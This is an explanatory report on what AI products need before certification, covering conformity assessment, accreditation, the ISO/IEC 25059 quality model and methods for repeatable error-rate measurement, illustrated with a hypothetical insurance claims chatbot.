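# From quality models to certification: what AI products need before they can be certified

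## What does it mean to certify an AI product?

A product certificate is a statement by an independent body that it has checked a product against written requirements and that the product meets them. Such certificates are common where buyers cannot easily judge quality for themselves. For example, the ENERGY STAR label on American household appliances relies on independent certification, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By 2021 similar programmes for artificial intelligence (AI) had begun to appear. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the government of Malta had already launched, and others that the European Commission, the engineers' association IEEE and Australia's Chief Scientist had proposed or were developing. Most certification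 vocabulary and procedures come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many of their technical standards jointly.

Suppose an insurer wants to put a chatbot on its website. A customer describes a loss, such as a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe, and the chatbot tells her whether her policy covers it. If the answer is wrong, she may miss out on a payment she is entitled to, or order repairs that the insurer will refuse to pay for. The insurer has to choose between two suppliers of such a chatbot.

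*AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), a report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, compares buying an AI product to buying a car. In its example, a customer asks a dealer how fast and safe a car is and how much it costs to run. The dealer has no figures. He answers that everyone is happy with the speed, and that the car is completely safe because it has certificates showing it meets all the regulations. Real car buyers don't have to rely on such answers, because regulators or product testers have measured fuel consumption and stopping distance. Buyers of a chatbot for insurance claims have little else to go on. ITU reports that existing metrics mostly describe low-level technical abilities of the underlying model, not the behaviour of the finished system. Purchasing departments struggle to write quality measures into a request for quotation because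 there are no widely agreed ones. An insurer that builds its own chatbot has the same problem when its engineers have to decide whether it is good enough to release.

The passage comes from a workshop summary, and ITU cites no survey of buyers to support it. It does fit Cihon and colleagues' account of why certificates exist. The insurer can see in a demonstration that a chatbot answers quickly and politely. It would need a great many conversations to find out whether the chatbot wrongly turns away one group of customers more often than another, and it cannot see from the outside how thoroughly the supplier tested the chatbot before release. An independent body can collect observations from that many conversations, and a supplier can open its records to that body.

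### Requirements, and who vouches for them

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in, for example, a law, a standard or a technical specification. It can be detailed (a hypothetical example is "the chatbot gives the correct ruling on at least 97 of 100 test claims") or general ("fit for its intended use"). Conformity assessment can apply to a product, a service, an organisation, a person or a claim.

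These definitions are broad, but they only let an assessor check a product against requirements that someone has stated. If nobody wrote down that the chatbot must handle questions in Turkish, you can't tell from the certificate whether it does, however careful the assessor was.

When an assessment ends well, someone issues a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. The general term for this is attestation, and its particular name depends on who issues it:

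- The first party is the organisation that provides the product. Its attestation is a declaration. A consultant who works for the supplier and under its control still counts as first party.
- The second party is anyone with a user's interest in the product, such as the insurer that tries out both chatbots before buying, a consumer organisation, or a regulator acting for the public. Its attestation has no special name.
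- The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Its attestation is certification.

A declaration can be a reasonable alternative to a certificate. Carnahan and Phelps describe it as the usual choice where a faulty product would do little harm, where the law punishes suppliers for selling products that fail the requirements, or where such products can be removed from the market. The supplier may also have paid an outside laboratory to do the tests behind its declaration. Everyday usage blurs the difference between the two terms. Cihon and colleagues, for example, count "self-certification" as a form of certification, whereas under ISO/IEC 17000 a supplier that certifies itself has made a declaration. When a brochure calls a product "certified", the buyer therefore needs to check who certified it.

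Neither document is a legal guarantee. According to a note to the definition of attestation, the assurance does not by itself create contractual or other legal rights. If the certified chatbot misleads a customer, the certificate alone gives her no claim against anyone.

### Who checks the checkers

NIST staff point out in a presentation that a third-party assessor has no interest in the deal between supplier and buyer but does have a financial interest in the assessment. Assessments are the service it sells, and a certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one.

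Accreditation is meant to limit this problem. An accreditation body examines certifiers, testing laboratories and inspection bodies, and formally confirms that they are competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. The restriction to specific activities matters in a new field like AI, because a laboratory accredited to test kettles has not been confirmed as competent to test chatbots.

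Each accreditation body declares that it complies with a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and peers from other accreditation bodies evaluate whether it does. No higher body inspects them, though in Europe they also hold a mandate from their governments. According to the International Accreditation Forum's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026), a single organisation has run the worldwide arrangement for recognising accredited results across borders since 1 January 2026. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation.

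Specialists do not fully agree on whether a certificate requires accreditation. In *AI Certification*, a paper from the German accreditation body DAkkS, Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited body may certify. The definition in ISO/IEC 17000 requires independence but does not mention accreditation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of guidelines 17067, lists accreditation as one of several ways a certifier can qualify. Read literally, the ISO/IEC texts allow a body without accreditation to issue a proper certificate, but the buyer then has no outside confirmation that the body is competent.

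### The steps of an assessment

Every assessment goes through the same functions, whether or not the product uses AI. ISO/IEC 17067 lists them as selection, determination, and a third function that combines review, decision and attestation. It treats surveillance, which practitioners often count as a fourth function, as the systematic repetition of assessment activities after the certificate is issued.

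During selection, the assessor specifies what is being assessed (which version of the chatbot, for which policies, in which languages) and gathers the material for the next step, such as a sample of several hundred past claims that experienced claims handlers have already decided.

During determination, the assessor collects the evidence. Testing establishes a characteristic by a set procedure, such as giving the chatbot the sampled claims and counting its wrong rulings. Inspection is an examination that can rely on professional judgement, as when an insurance lawyer reads the chatbot's explanations and decides whether a layperson would misunderstand them. In an audit, the assessor obtains information about the object, often from records, and objectively evaluates how far the object meets the requirements.

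Then comes the decision, which the drafters call the defining activity of conformity assessment. A reviewer first considers whether the evidence is suitable and adequate. Someone then decides whether the product has met the requirements, and if it has, the body issues the certificate. People tend to overlook this step because they treat a good test result as a certificate. A test result holds only for the items tested, here a few hundred answers, while the certificate can cover the whole product, including answers to questions that no tester thought of. Somebody has to take responsibility for extending the result to the whole product, which is a bigger extrapolation for a system that may respond differently to two phrasings of the same question than for kettles off one production line.

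Surveillance keeps the certificate valid. It may involve repeated tests, new audits or continuous automated monitoring, and is most justified where the product can change significantly over time. NIST's presentation expresses the concern as "What about assurances next week?" ITU reports that AI models now update weekly, so certificates issued once a year quickly become outdated. If the supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot in March, a certificate from January no longer describes the product customers are using.

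### Certifying a product and certifying an organisation

In product certification, the certification body assesses the AI system or service itself. In management system certification, it assesses how an organisation runs its AI work: its policies, division of responsibilities, records and way of correcting mistakes. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is of the second type.

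To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier must satisfy auditors that it has an orderly way of developing and monitoring its AI systems, but the auditors don't measure how often its chatbot misjudges a burst pipe. People also mistake certificates to ISO 9001, the much older standard for quality management, for judgments of a product. Companies certified to ISO 9001 are therefore not supposed to show the mark on products or packaging, where people would read it that way.

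Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless make a serious case for management system certificates. For complex models such as deep neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to examine directly, there are not yet accepted scientific methods for assessing some technical requirements. A management system lets the organisation restrict the conditions in which the model operates, monitor those conditions, and partly control its inputs and outputs. This limits the damage from behaviour nobody can fully predict, and Kuch and Kirmes call these certificates the only trust anchor available for such systems. The insurer therefore has good reason to ask both suppliers for a certificate, but if both have one, the certificates won't help it decide which chatbot is better.

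### The chain behind a product certificate

Six things must exist before an assessor can start work on answering the insurer's question with a certificate. In logical order, they are agreed terms, defined quality characteristics, measurement methods, requirements with limits, a certification scheme, and accredited bodies to apply it.

Without agreed terms, people use the same word to mean different things. One supplier may call its chatbot robust because it copes with spelling mistakes, another because it resists attempts to trick it, and both may be right. ITU finds the same problem among standard-setters. ISO, NIST, IEEE, ITU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) all have rich vocabularies for risk, control and evidence, but these overlap only in part. Translating between them is slow and prone to error, and test results become hard to compare across borders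 or sectors.

Terms alone do not settle which aspects of quality count. A quality model does this with a structured list of characteristics, such as robustness or transparency. Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to show the danger of an incomplete list. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, even if every cord passes. Similarly, assessing a chatbot only on its general command of language would leave its rulings on claims unchecked.

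A characteristic also needs a method of measurement, which starts with a measurand, the exact quantity a test is meant to measure. "Accuracy" is too vague to be a measurand because it could mean the share of all rulings that are correct or the share of valid claims that the chatbot recognises as valid. The same chatbot may score well on the first and badly on the second. Without a common measurand and procedure, two competent laboratories can test the same product and report different numbers. Kuch and Kirmes think suppliers' own tests do not solve this problem, because a developer's method has to work for one system, while an assessor's must give comparable and reproducible results across many.

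Measurements then need limits, because a score of 94 per cent is neither a pass nor a fail until someone has set the pass mark. Without limits, it is hard for a product to fail. ISO/IEC 17067 recommends stating requirements, where possible, as results with limiting values and tolerances, in words that different bodies will apply in the same way. ISO/IEC's vocabulary does permit general requirements, and an experienced inspector can judge whether a product is "fit for its intended use" without a number. But another inspector may judge differently, and the buyer cannot tell whose standard was stricter. Governments also differ in the standards they apply. ITU cites joint testing by Japan and the United Kingdom, on whether the safeguards of language models hold in languages other than English, as an example of how national risk thresholds can affect a shared exercise.

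The certification scheme is the set of rules for what a body assesses, against which requirements, and how. There is always a scheme, since the drafters allow for one that exists only orally, but it may lack enough detail. They warn that where each body chooses its own activities, assessments under the same scheme can differ significantly, and two identical certificates may represent very different amounts of work. For AI, international guidance on building schemes was still unfinished in late 2026. DIN's *Information technology* (2026), the German standards institute's listing of the draft ISO/IEC 42007, gives a public enquiry period that ran until 3 November.

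Finally, a competent certifier has to apply all this, and accreditation is how outsiders learn which certifiers are competent. Without it, buyers have to rely on the certifier's own claims about its work, and foreign authorities have less reason to accept the result, even if the work is excellent.

Writing in 2024, Kuch and Kirmes judged that the general procedures for certifying products were largely in place and needed no special version for AI. They found the gaps in the middle of this chain, which lacked proven measurands for bias, robustness and security, as well as thresholds, reproducible test methods, and schemes for particular sectors and technologies. Because they oversee certifiers, they may be inclined to favour the existing procedures, but that bias is less likely to explain their list of what is missing. The list also largely matches the complaint in ITU's report that buyers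 have no agreed measures.

An accredited body can therefore follow its procedures correctly and still issue a certificate that provides very little assurance. Whitewashing means using a certificate to claim more assurance than the underlying requirements and tests can support. In ITU's comparison, a car dealer does this when he shows papers, which may be genuine, that the car meets the regulations and concludes that it is completely safe.

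## What do the standards on AI terms and quality define?

Product certification first requires agreed terms and defined quality characteristics, and published standards already provide both for AI. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a vocabulary for AI (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO/IEC 25059 defines a quality model for AI systems that extends ISO/IEC 25010, the model for ordinary software (ISO/IEC, 2023). The insurer can use these standards to write down fairly precisely what it wants to know about the two chatbots, but they don't specify how good a chatbot has to be.

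### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, to meet objectives that people have set. The claims chatbot fits this definition. The standard also gives some familiar words meanings that outsiders may not expect. A "prediction" is the primary output of any AI system, whether or not it concerns the future, so the chatbot's ruling on the burst pipe is a prediction. "Performance" is a measurable result, so it can refer to the speed of the answers as well as their accuracy.

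Two definitions matter to anyone who reads a test report. Test data must not overlap with training data, the material the model learned from. If a supplier tests its chatbot on claims it also used for training, those claims don't properly count as test data, and the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot will handle new ones. "Ground truth" is the answer attached to a labelled example, and ISO/IEC adds that this answer does not always match the real world. If a claims handler rejected a valid claim by mistake and the supplier uses her decision as the label, a chatbot that correctly accepts the claim will be marked wrong.

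Later standards adopt these definitions by reference. ISO/IEC 25059 uses the vocabulary throughout. An early draft of ISO/IEC 42007, *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), takes its definition of an AI system and most of its long list of AI properties from the same vocabulary. An assessor who works with a quality model, a test method and the rules of a scheme needs "AI system" to mean the same thing in all of them.

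The dependence also has the drawback that an improved definition in the vocabulary has no effect on the quality model until a committee revises the model too. ISO/IEC 25059 refers to the vocabulary's 2022 edition, and under ISO/IEC's rules only that edition then applies. The 2022 edition was published a few months before ChatGPT was released. In June 2026, ISO still listed an amendment on generative AI as a draft, with its vote closed, and had just registered a second amendment. A committee writing about chatbots like the insurer's therefore had to work with terms that largely predate them.

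### How ISO/IEC 25010 divides up quality

People who call a program "good" may mean different things, such as that it is fast or that it protects personal data. ISO/IEC 25010 separates these qualities into characteristics and divides each characteristic into sub-characteristics. Reliability, for instance, consists of faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The standard is part of the SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation) series.

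The 2011 edition had eight characteristics. In 2023 ISO and IEC added safety and renamed two others. The table lists the nine current characteristics with their meanings as summarised in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* (arc42 is a project that publishes material on software architecture). The examples are hypothetical, and the last column shows where the additions for AI belong.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the claims chatbot | Added or modified for AI |
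|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functions meet stated and implied needs | It can rule on every type of loss in the policy | Functional adaptability; functional correctness (modified) |
| Performance efficiency | Performance relative to the resources used | Computing power per answer | Environmental sustainability (draft second edition only) |
| Compatibility | Works alongside other products and exchanges information with them | It reads policies from the insurer's database | None |
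| Interaction capability (formerly usability) | Users can reach their goals with it | A customer without legal training understands the answer | User controllability; transparency |
| Reliability | Performs its functions for a specified period | It keeps working on the night of a storm | Robustness |
| Security | Protects data and limits access | No customer sees another's policy | Intervenability |
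| Maintainability | Maintainers can modify it efficiently | Staff can update it when policy wording changes | None |
| Flexibility (formerly portability) | Adapts to other environments | It can move to another data centre | None |
| Safety | Avoids harm to people, business and property | It doesn't send anyone to a wet fuse box | None |

All of this concerns product quality, the properties of the software itself. A separate model describes quality in use, or how well the product works for particular people using it for a particular purpose. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) lists the five characteristics of this model in the older edition as effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage. A chatbot can have the same product quality at two insurers but very different quality in use, for example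 if one insurer's customers are mostly elderly and phone to check every answer.

### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI

ISO/IEC lists four ways in which AI systems can differ from other software. They can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, behave probabilistically, and adapt while in operation. The 2023 edition keeps all the characteristics of the older model. It adds five sub-characteristics to product quality and two to quality in use, and it changes the interpretation of one existing sub-characteristic.

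User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time while the system is working. For the customer with the ruined floor, this could mean a button that passes her conversation to a human claims handler.

Intervenability means that an operator can act in time "to prevent harm or hazard". The operator must be able to see what state the system is in and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. If the chatbot starts rejecting every water claim, the insurer needs to notice and replace the chatbot's decisions with a promise that an employee will call.

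Functional adaptability is how well a system can acquire information from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use it in later predictions. Continuous learning is one way to do this, but a system that switches between fixed models as circumstances change also qualifies. ISO/IEC warns that more adaptability is not always better. A system that learns from its own uncertain decisions can entrench them. For example, if few customers object when the chatbot rejects doubtful claims, and it treats their silence as confirmation, it will reject such claims more and more confidently.

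Robustness is how far a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", including external interference and inputs that are unfamiliar, biased, invalid or deliberately hostile. It therefore covers both coping with spelling mistakes and resisting attempts at trickery, and a supplier that has shown only one of these has only partly demonstrated robustness.

The draft that went to a vote in July 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2022) still defined robustness by the system's level of "performance", adapting the entry in the vocabulary. Performance can be any measurable result, so a chatbot that kept answering within two seconds while its rulings deteriorated could have counted as robust. The later change from "performance" to "functional correctness" excludes that case.

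Transparency is the extent to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. This information can cover training data, models, test results, logs or design assumptions. It helps buyers choose a suitable system and makes malfunctions easier to investigate. Transparency is part of usability in the product quality model and part of satisfaction in the quality-in-use model.

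The remaining addition, societal and ethical risk mitigation, belongs to quality in use and is how far a system reduces potential risk to society. According to a note, it includes accountability, fairness, privacy, human control of technology, respect for the rule of law and labour practices, among other things. It is by far the loosest of the seven. A single rating for all of these would mean very little, and fairness has no entry of its own, though the insurer would surely want to examine it separately. Natale mentions that the committee left explainability to other standards.

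### Correctness when errors are normal

Functional correctness keeps its definition from the older model, which is how far a product "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". ISO/IEC added a note that AI systems, particularly those that use machine learning, do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. Machine-learning methods are often probabilistic, so some rate of error is expected.

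The note changes what an assessor can conclude. Conventional software usually gives the same result for the same input. If a premium calculator gets a sum wrong, it has a defect that a programmer can find and repair. But a single ruling by the chatbot, right or wrong, does not show whether the product works, so the assessor has to find out how often it is right over many cases.

ISO/IEC asks for careful measurement of both correctness and incorrectness. Systems with the same share of correct answers can make errors that harm different people. For example, two insurance chatbots might each rule correctly on 95 of 100 claims, but the first rejects five valid claims and the second promises payment on five invalid ones. The first harms customers who are entitled to money, and the second harms customers who order repairs because they trust its promise. Which error is worse depends on the insurer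 and its customers.

Since some errors are normal, the requirements also have to set how many are acceptable. The standard's wording is "needed degree of precision", which leaves the number to whoever writes the requirements. They can't demand the maximum of every quality, because according to ISO/IEC, functional correctness, robustness and performance efficiency can conflict. For instance, a smaller model may answer faster and more cheaply but be wrong more often.

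### The draft second edition

The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 came out in 2023 but refers to the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which ISO and IEC replaced that same year. One of the main purposes of the second edition, which circulates in Europe as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is to align the standard with the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. It adopts the new names and the new characteristic of safety. The product model now has 46 sub-characteristics, including six added for AI and one, functional correctness, modified from the original.

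The sixth addition is environmental sustainability, which CEN's draft places under performance efficiency. Its definition doesn't work well because it describes a state in which the ecosystem and its functions continue for present and future generations, which no laboratory can measure on a chatbot. The other additions are defined as degrees to which a system has some property. Environmental risk mitigation, a new term under quality in use, is closer to something an assessor could examine, because it concerns how far a product reduces risks such as pollution, waste and the depletion of resources. The draft was evidently unfinished in other places too, since its entry for the verb "control" repeats a note about social sustainability from the entry before it.

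A larger change is a third model, for the quality of AI services. The drafters' reason is that people and organisations need good support for their AI systems. The model introduces three terms:

- Traceability is how far the outcomes of a service can be followed back to the needs of its users, or forward from them.
- Service adaptability is how far a service can change with factors such as the skill of employees or the style of communication with users.
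- Customizability is how far the supplier can tailor the service when users request it.

"Traceability" is likely to be misunderstood, because many readers will take it to mean that someone can trace a ruling back to the policy clause and the data behind it. In ISO/IEC 25059, that ability is part of transparency, which covers documenting the flow of data and the rules applied at each step. A supplier could truthfully report good traceability in the new sense because its service matches what the insurer ordered, even if nobody can reconstruct why the chatbot rejected a claim.

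National standards bodies voted on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a draft with voting closed. By September, arc42 mentioned a final draft, the usual next stage, but gave no date for it. CEN expects to publish the standard in July 2027. Until then, the 2023 edition remains current. Australia and Europe adopted that edition without changes as Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024).

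### What the quality model cannot settle

ISO/IEC intends the model to provide consistent terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating quality, and to serve as a checklist for completeness. An insurer that has written ten requirements about correct rulings can go through the list and realise that it forgot to ask how to switch the chatbot off. The model contains no pass marks for any of these characteristics. A chatbot whose accuracy collapses at the first spelling mistake still has some degree of robustness. If a supplier advertises its chatbot as "certified to ISO/IEC 25059", the insurer should therefore ask which requirements the certifier checked. According to ISO, a planned new edition of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 25058, is meant to supply measures for these characteristics.

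The quality model is also very flexible. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, compares it with several existing evaluations, including HELM, a large comparison of language models from Stanford University. HELM covers toxicity, which is not in the quality model. Trenta nevertheless concludes that HELM's measures and method comply with the ISO standards on AI quality, even if nobody intended them to. They comply because the SQuaRE series allows users to define their own characteristics and measures. This makes the framework adaptable to new technology, but a buyer learns little from the claim that an evaluation is "in line with ISO quality standards", because few serious evaluations would fail to qualify.

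Trenta sees a related limit on comparisons. An organisation can always measure its own product and rate it against its own target, but comparing different products is much harder, even when they perform the same task, because they differ in models, training data and conditions of use. The insurer faces this difficulty because each supplier can report that its chatbot met its own target for functional correctness, and the two targets may have nothing in common.

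Some of the characteristics overlap. User controllability, intervenability and operability (an older sub-characteristic, about how well a system's attributes let people operate and control it) all concern human control. ISO/IEC distinguishes them by who acts and why, and calls intervenability more fundamental than operability because intervenability serves to prevent harm. In practice, a single stop button could count towards all three. For more on controllability, the first edition mistakenly refers readers to a part of the vocabulary about examples of machine-learning algorithms, which the draft second edition corrects. Transparency appears in two models and again in the note on societal and ethical risk mitigation. An assessor who adds up ratings without noticing this will count the same documentation several times.

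A regulation may have its own term for a concept similar to one in ISO's vocabulary, and a drafting note in ISO/IEC's 2024 text on certification schemes raises the question of how to handle this. For example, ISO defines "intended use" as the purposes for which developers designed, trained and tested a system. The drafters note that the EU's AI Act instead uses "intended purpose", about 50 times, and that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. This can affect what a certificate covers. Suppose a supplier designed and tested its chatbot for home insurance, but its sales staff also recommend it for travel policies. A certificate limited to ISO's intended use would cover only home insurance, while a court or regulator might also consider what the sales staff promised.

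### Twenty-five properties, and which ones to assess

The same 2024 text lists 25 properties of AI systems that someone might want to certify, from accuracy and availability to usability and verifiability, and five more for systems in use. The list doesn't closely match the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059. It has "accuracy" where the model has functional correctness, and it includes "truthfulness", which has no counterpart in the model. It also includes "quality" and "trustworthiness" as separate items, although each would normally cover many of the others.

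Some early readers objected that if a scheme included every property, evaluating a single AI system would be nearly impossible and "take forever". ISO/IEC's drafters replied that scheme owners can choose which properties to include and will probably start with a few. The list is meant to ensure that everyone uses the same name and meaning for each property. The drafters also expected the list to shrink, since a property that nobody can turn into specified requirements cannot be assessed and would probably be dropped.

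I think the reply deals with the objection about time, but it leaves two other problems.

An owner who can choose freely may choose the properties that are easiest to pass. In June 2024, the properties were also barely specified beyond their names. An annex has a table with a row for each property and columns for its description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but all of those cells are blank.

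To choose sensibly which characteristics to assess, assessors need to consider a product's risks as well as its qualities. A quality-based description starts from a list of characteristics and records how far the product has each one. A risk-based description starts from the harm the product could do and works back to whatever would prevent it. An annex to ISO/IEC 25059, included in both the first edition and the draft second edition, compares the two approaches. Quality-based descriptions are easier to compare because every product goes through the same list, but the list doesn't show which items matter most. Risk-based descriptions set priorities, but two assessors who imagine different harms will examine different things. The two approaches work well together, and ISO/IEC's 2024 text recommends that scheme owners use a risk-based approach to select the properties they will assess.

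For the insurer, the main harm is that a customer believes a wrong ruling and loses money. This makes functional correctness the first characteristic to assess. Robustness comes second, because wrong rulings are probably more common when customers describe a loss in an unusual way, write in Turkish or try to persuade the chatbot to say yes. Transparency is third, because a customer is more likely to catch a mistake if she can see which policy terms the chatbot applied and knows its limits.

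Intervenability also matters, but it depends heavily on the insurer's own staff and procedures, which a certificate for the supplier's product would not cover. Fairness does not need its own entry on this short list if the assessor reports functional correctness and robustness for each group of customers as well as overall. The results would then show, for example, that a chatbot is right for 97 per cent of German speakers but 80 per cent of Turkish speakers.

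## How is a quality characteristic turned into a repeatable measurement?

The insurer cares most about functional correctness, but a laboratory cannot measure it directly. The laboratory must first define the measurand, which is exactly what it will count. It then needs a set of test claims with reference answers, a procedure for putting the claims to the chatbot and marking its replies, and a way to report the result with its uncertainty. ISO and IEC have published a general process for this and some guidance for AI, but they leave most of the decisions to whoever runs the evaluation.

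### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose a customer tells an insurer's chatbot that a leaking pipe has ruined her kitchen floor and asks whether her policy covers the damage. The policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones, and she hasn't said how long the pipe was leaking. The chatbot answers yes. An inspector later finds that the leak was sudden, and the insurer pays.

A laboratory will mark the chatbot's answer as correct if it compares the answer with the insurer's final decision, but as wrong if it asks what the policy supports given only what the customer wrote, because the chatbot should have asked about the leak. The stricter definition fits the insurer's concern better, since a chatbot that guesses will mislead other customers even if it guessed correctly for this one.

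The definition also has to cover answers that are partly right and claims that the chatbot passes to an employee. The chatbot might say yes but omit that the customer must pay the first €500 herself. It might also pass on every difficult claim, which would keep its error rate low but make it nearly useless. The laboratory could count an answer as wrong if it misstates or omits anything that affects the payment, and report separately how often the chatbot passes a claim on.

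With those decisions made, the measurand might be the percentage of home insurance claims described by customers in German for which version 3.2 of the chatbot gives a wrong answer in its first reply. A laboratory that tests another version or lets the customer ask a follow-up question is measuring a different quantity.

ISO/IEC 25040, the SQuaRE standard for running an evaluation, uses the term "information need" for what someone wants to know about a product. *JIS X25040*, a draft Japanese edition from the Japanese Standards Association with the same technical content, illustrates it with a server. No user sits at the server waiting for a reply, so the evaluator measures how many requests it can handle instead of how quickly it responds to one. A single characteristic can involve several information needs, and each requires its own measurement. The insurer, for example, wants to know how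 often the chatbot rejects valid claims and how often it promises payment on invalid ones.

### Who marks the answers

Past claims have recorded decisions, but some of those decisions are wrong, and they don't show whether a chatbot's explanation is accurate. ISO/IEC TS 25058, a guide to evaluating AI systems, suggests that a panel of experts review the test results when an AI system replaces expert judgment (ISO/IEC, 2024). The laboratory might appoint two insurance lawyers to mark every reply separately, without knowing which supplier's chatbot wrote it.

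The lawyers will not always agree. Suppose that, of 400 replies, both consider 352 right and 20 wrong, but they disagree about the other 28. If the laboratory counts the disputed replies as right, the error rate is 5 per cent, and if it counts them as wrong, the rate is 12 per cent. It could also ask a third lawyer to decide, which would produce a figure in between. The laboratory should choose its rule before it sees any results, because otherwise it may be tempted to choose the one that pleases its client.

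It should also report how often the lawyers disagreed. Here they agree on 93 per cent of the replies, which sounds better than it is. Most replies are right, so even two people who marked at random, but called the same share of replies wrong as the lawyers did, would agree most of the time. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

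If each lawyer marks 34 of the 400 replies as wrong, chance alone would produce about 84 per cent agreement. Kappa is then about 0.55, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value often means that the definition of a correct answer is unclear and needs rewriting before the test continues.

Reviewers can disagree about simpler questions than insurance cover. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) surveyed research on AI audits. Its reviewers used written criteria to decide which documents to include, and agreed on 82 per cent of the first 50. All three reviewers then discussed the disputed documents until they reached a decision.

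Paying lawyers to grade tens of thousands of replies is too expensive, so test developers often use other AI models as judges. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, did this for AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. MLCommons combined several existing evaluator models and trained them further until it judged that they applied its written standard accurately enough.

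An automated judge's mistakes distort the measured error rate. Suppose the judge misses a quarter of the wrong answers and marks 2 per cent of the right ones as wrong. A chatbot that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will appear to be wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time, while one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time will appear to be wrong only 16.6 per cent of the time. A laboratory can estimate and correct this distortion if lawyers also mark a random sample of the replies.

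### Running the test

The laboratory has to record which version of the chatbot it tested and with what settings. This is especially important for systems that continue to learn, because their quality can rise or fall after the test. Trenta notes that some manufacturers sell their AI devices "frozen" so that buyers get the behaviour that was measured.

Even a frozen chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, because many language models choose their words partly at random. An error rate of 8 per cent could mean that the chatbot always gets the same 8 per cent of claims wrong, or that every claim has an 8 per cent chance of a wrong answer. A single run cannot distinguish the two cases, but repeated runs can. If the laboratory puts each claim to the chatbot five times, it will find at least one wrong answer for 8 per cent of claims in the first case and for about 34 per cent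 in the second (1 − 0.92⁵). The two cases call for different repairs. If the chatbot always fails on the same claims, for instance, the supplier can look for a policy clause that it misreads.

Small changes in wording can matter as well. ISO/IEC TS 25058 includes metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. The ruling should stay the same if the customer writes "pipe exploded" instead of "pipe burst", but it should change if she adds that the pipe had been dripping since last winter. The tester can find inconsistent answers this way without knowing the correct ruling on either claim.

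ISO/IEC recommends testing on data that represents the system's actual conditions of use, and separately on known groups of people to detect bias. A laboratory can collect such data itself, but it depends on the supplier to disclose whether any of it was used in training.

### Why two laboratories can report different error rates

Suppose two laboratories test the chatbot using the same definition, judges and procedure. The chatbot wrongly rejects 10 per cent of valid claims and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of invalid ones. Laboratory A takes its test claims from the insurer's ordinary files, where most claims are valid, while Laboratory B uses a collection of disputed cases, where most are invalid.

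| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims in the test set | 300 | 100 |
| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 30 | 10 |
| Invalid claims in the test set | 100 | 300 |
| Invalid claims wrongly accepted | 2 | 6 |
| Total errors | 32 of 400 | 16 of 400 |
| Error rate | 8% | 4% |

The chatbot appears twice as good in Laboratory B, although neither laboratory made a mistake. Their results would have matched exactly if they had reported the two types of error separately.

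Each laboratory should also report its uncertainty. For an error rate p measured on n randomly chosen claims, the 95 per cent margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Laboratory A can report 8 per cent, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, and Laboratory B can report 4 per cent, plus or minus 1.9. These margins cover only the uncertainty from sampling claims at random. If both laboratories tested a hundred times as many claims, their margins would shrink to a fraction of a point, but they would still report about 8 and 4 per cent respectively. A complete statement of uncertainty would also include disagreement between judges and variation between runs, and name the population of claims that the figure describes.

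### The evaluation process in ISO/IEC 25040

A laboratory that wants others to be able to repeat its test can organise the work according to ISO/IEC 25040. The second edition, which ISO/IEC (2024) published in September 2024, covers software, data and IT services. It divides an evaluation into five steps:

1. Define the evaluation: its purpose, the product, the quality criteria and how rigorous the work must be.
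2. Design it: which components to examine separately, how to measure and rate them, and what the output will be.
3. Plan it: tasks, staff and schedule, with the agreement of everyone involved.
4. Execute it and record the measurements.
5. Conclude it: review the results with the client, write the report, and keep or dispose of the data.

This process has three technical tasks. Measurement produces a number, such as an error rate of 8 per cent. Rating compares the number with levels that the evaluator set beforehand, such as "good" or "poor". Analysis combines the ratings into a judgment of the whole product.

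The most useful idea for making tests repeatable is the quality rating module, a package that contains the measures, test conditions, rating levels and assumptions for a particular category of product. A template module leaves some of these open so that evaluators can adapt it. If insurers agreed on a module for claims chatbots that fixed the mix of valid and invalid claims, differences in that mix would no longer cause Laboratories A and B to get different results. ISO/IEC states that ISO/IEC 25040 provides no specific test methods, so somebody has to write the module.

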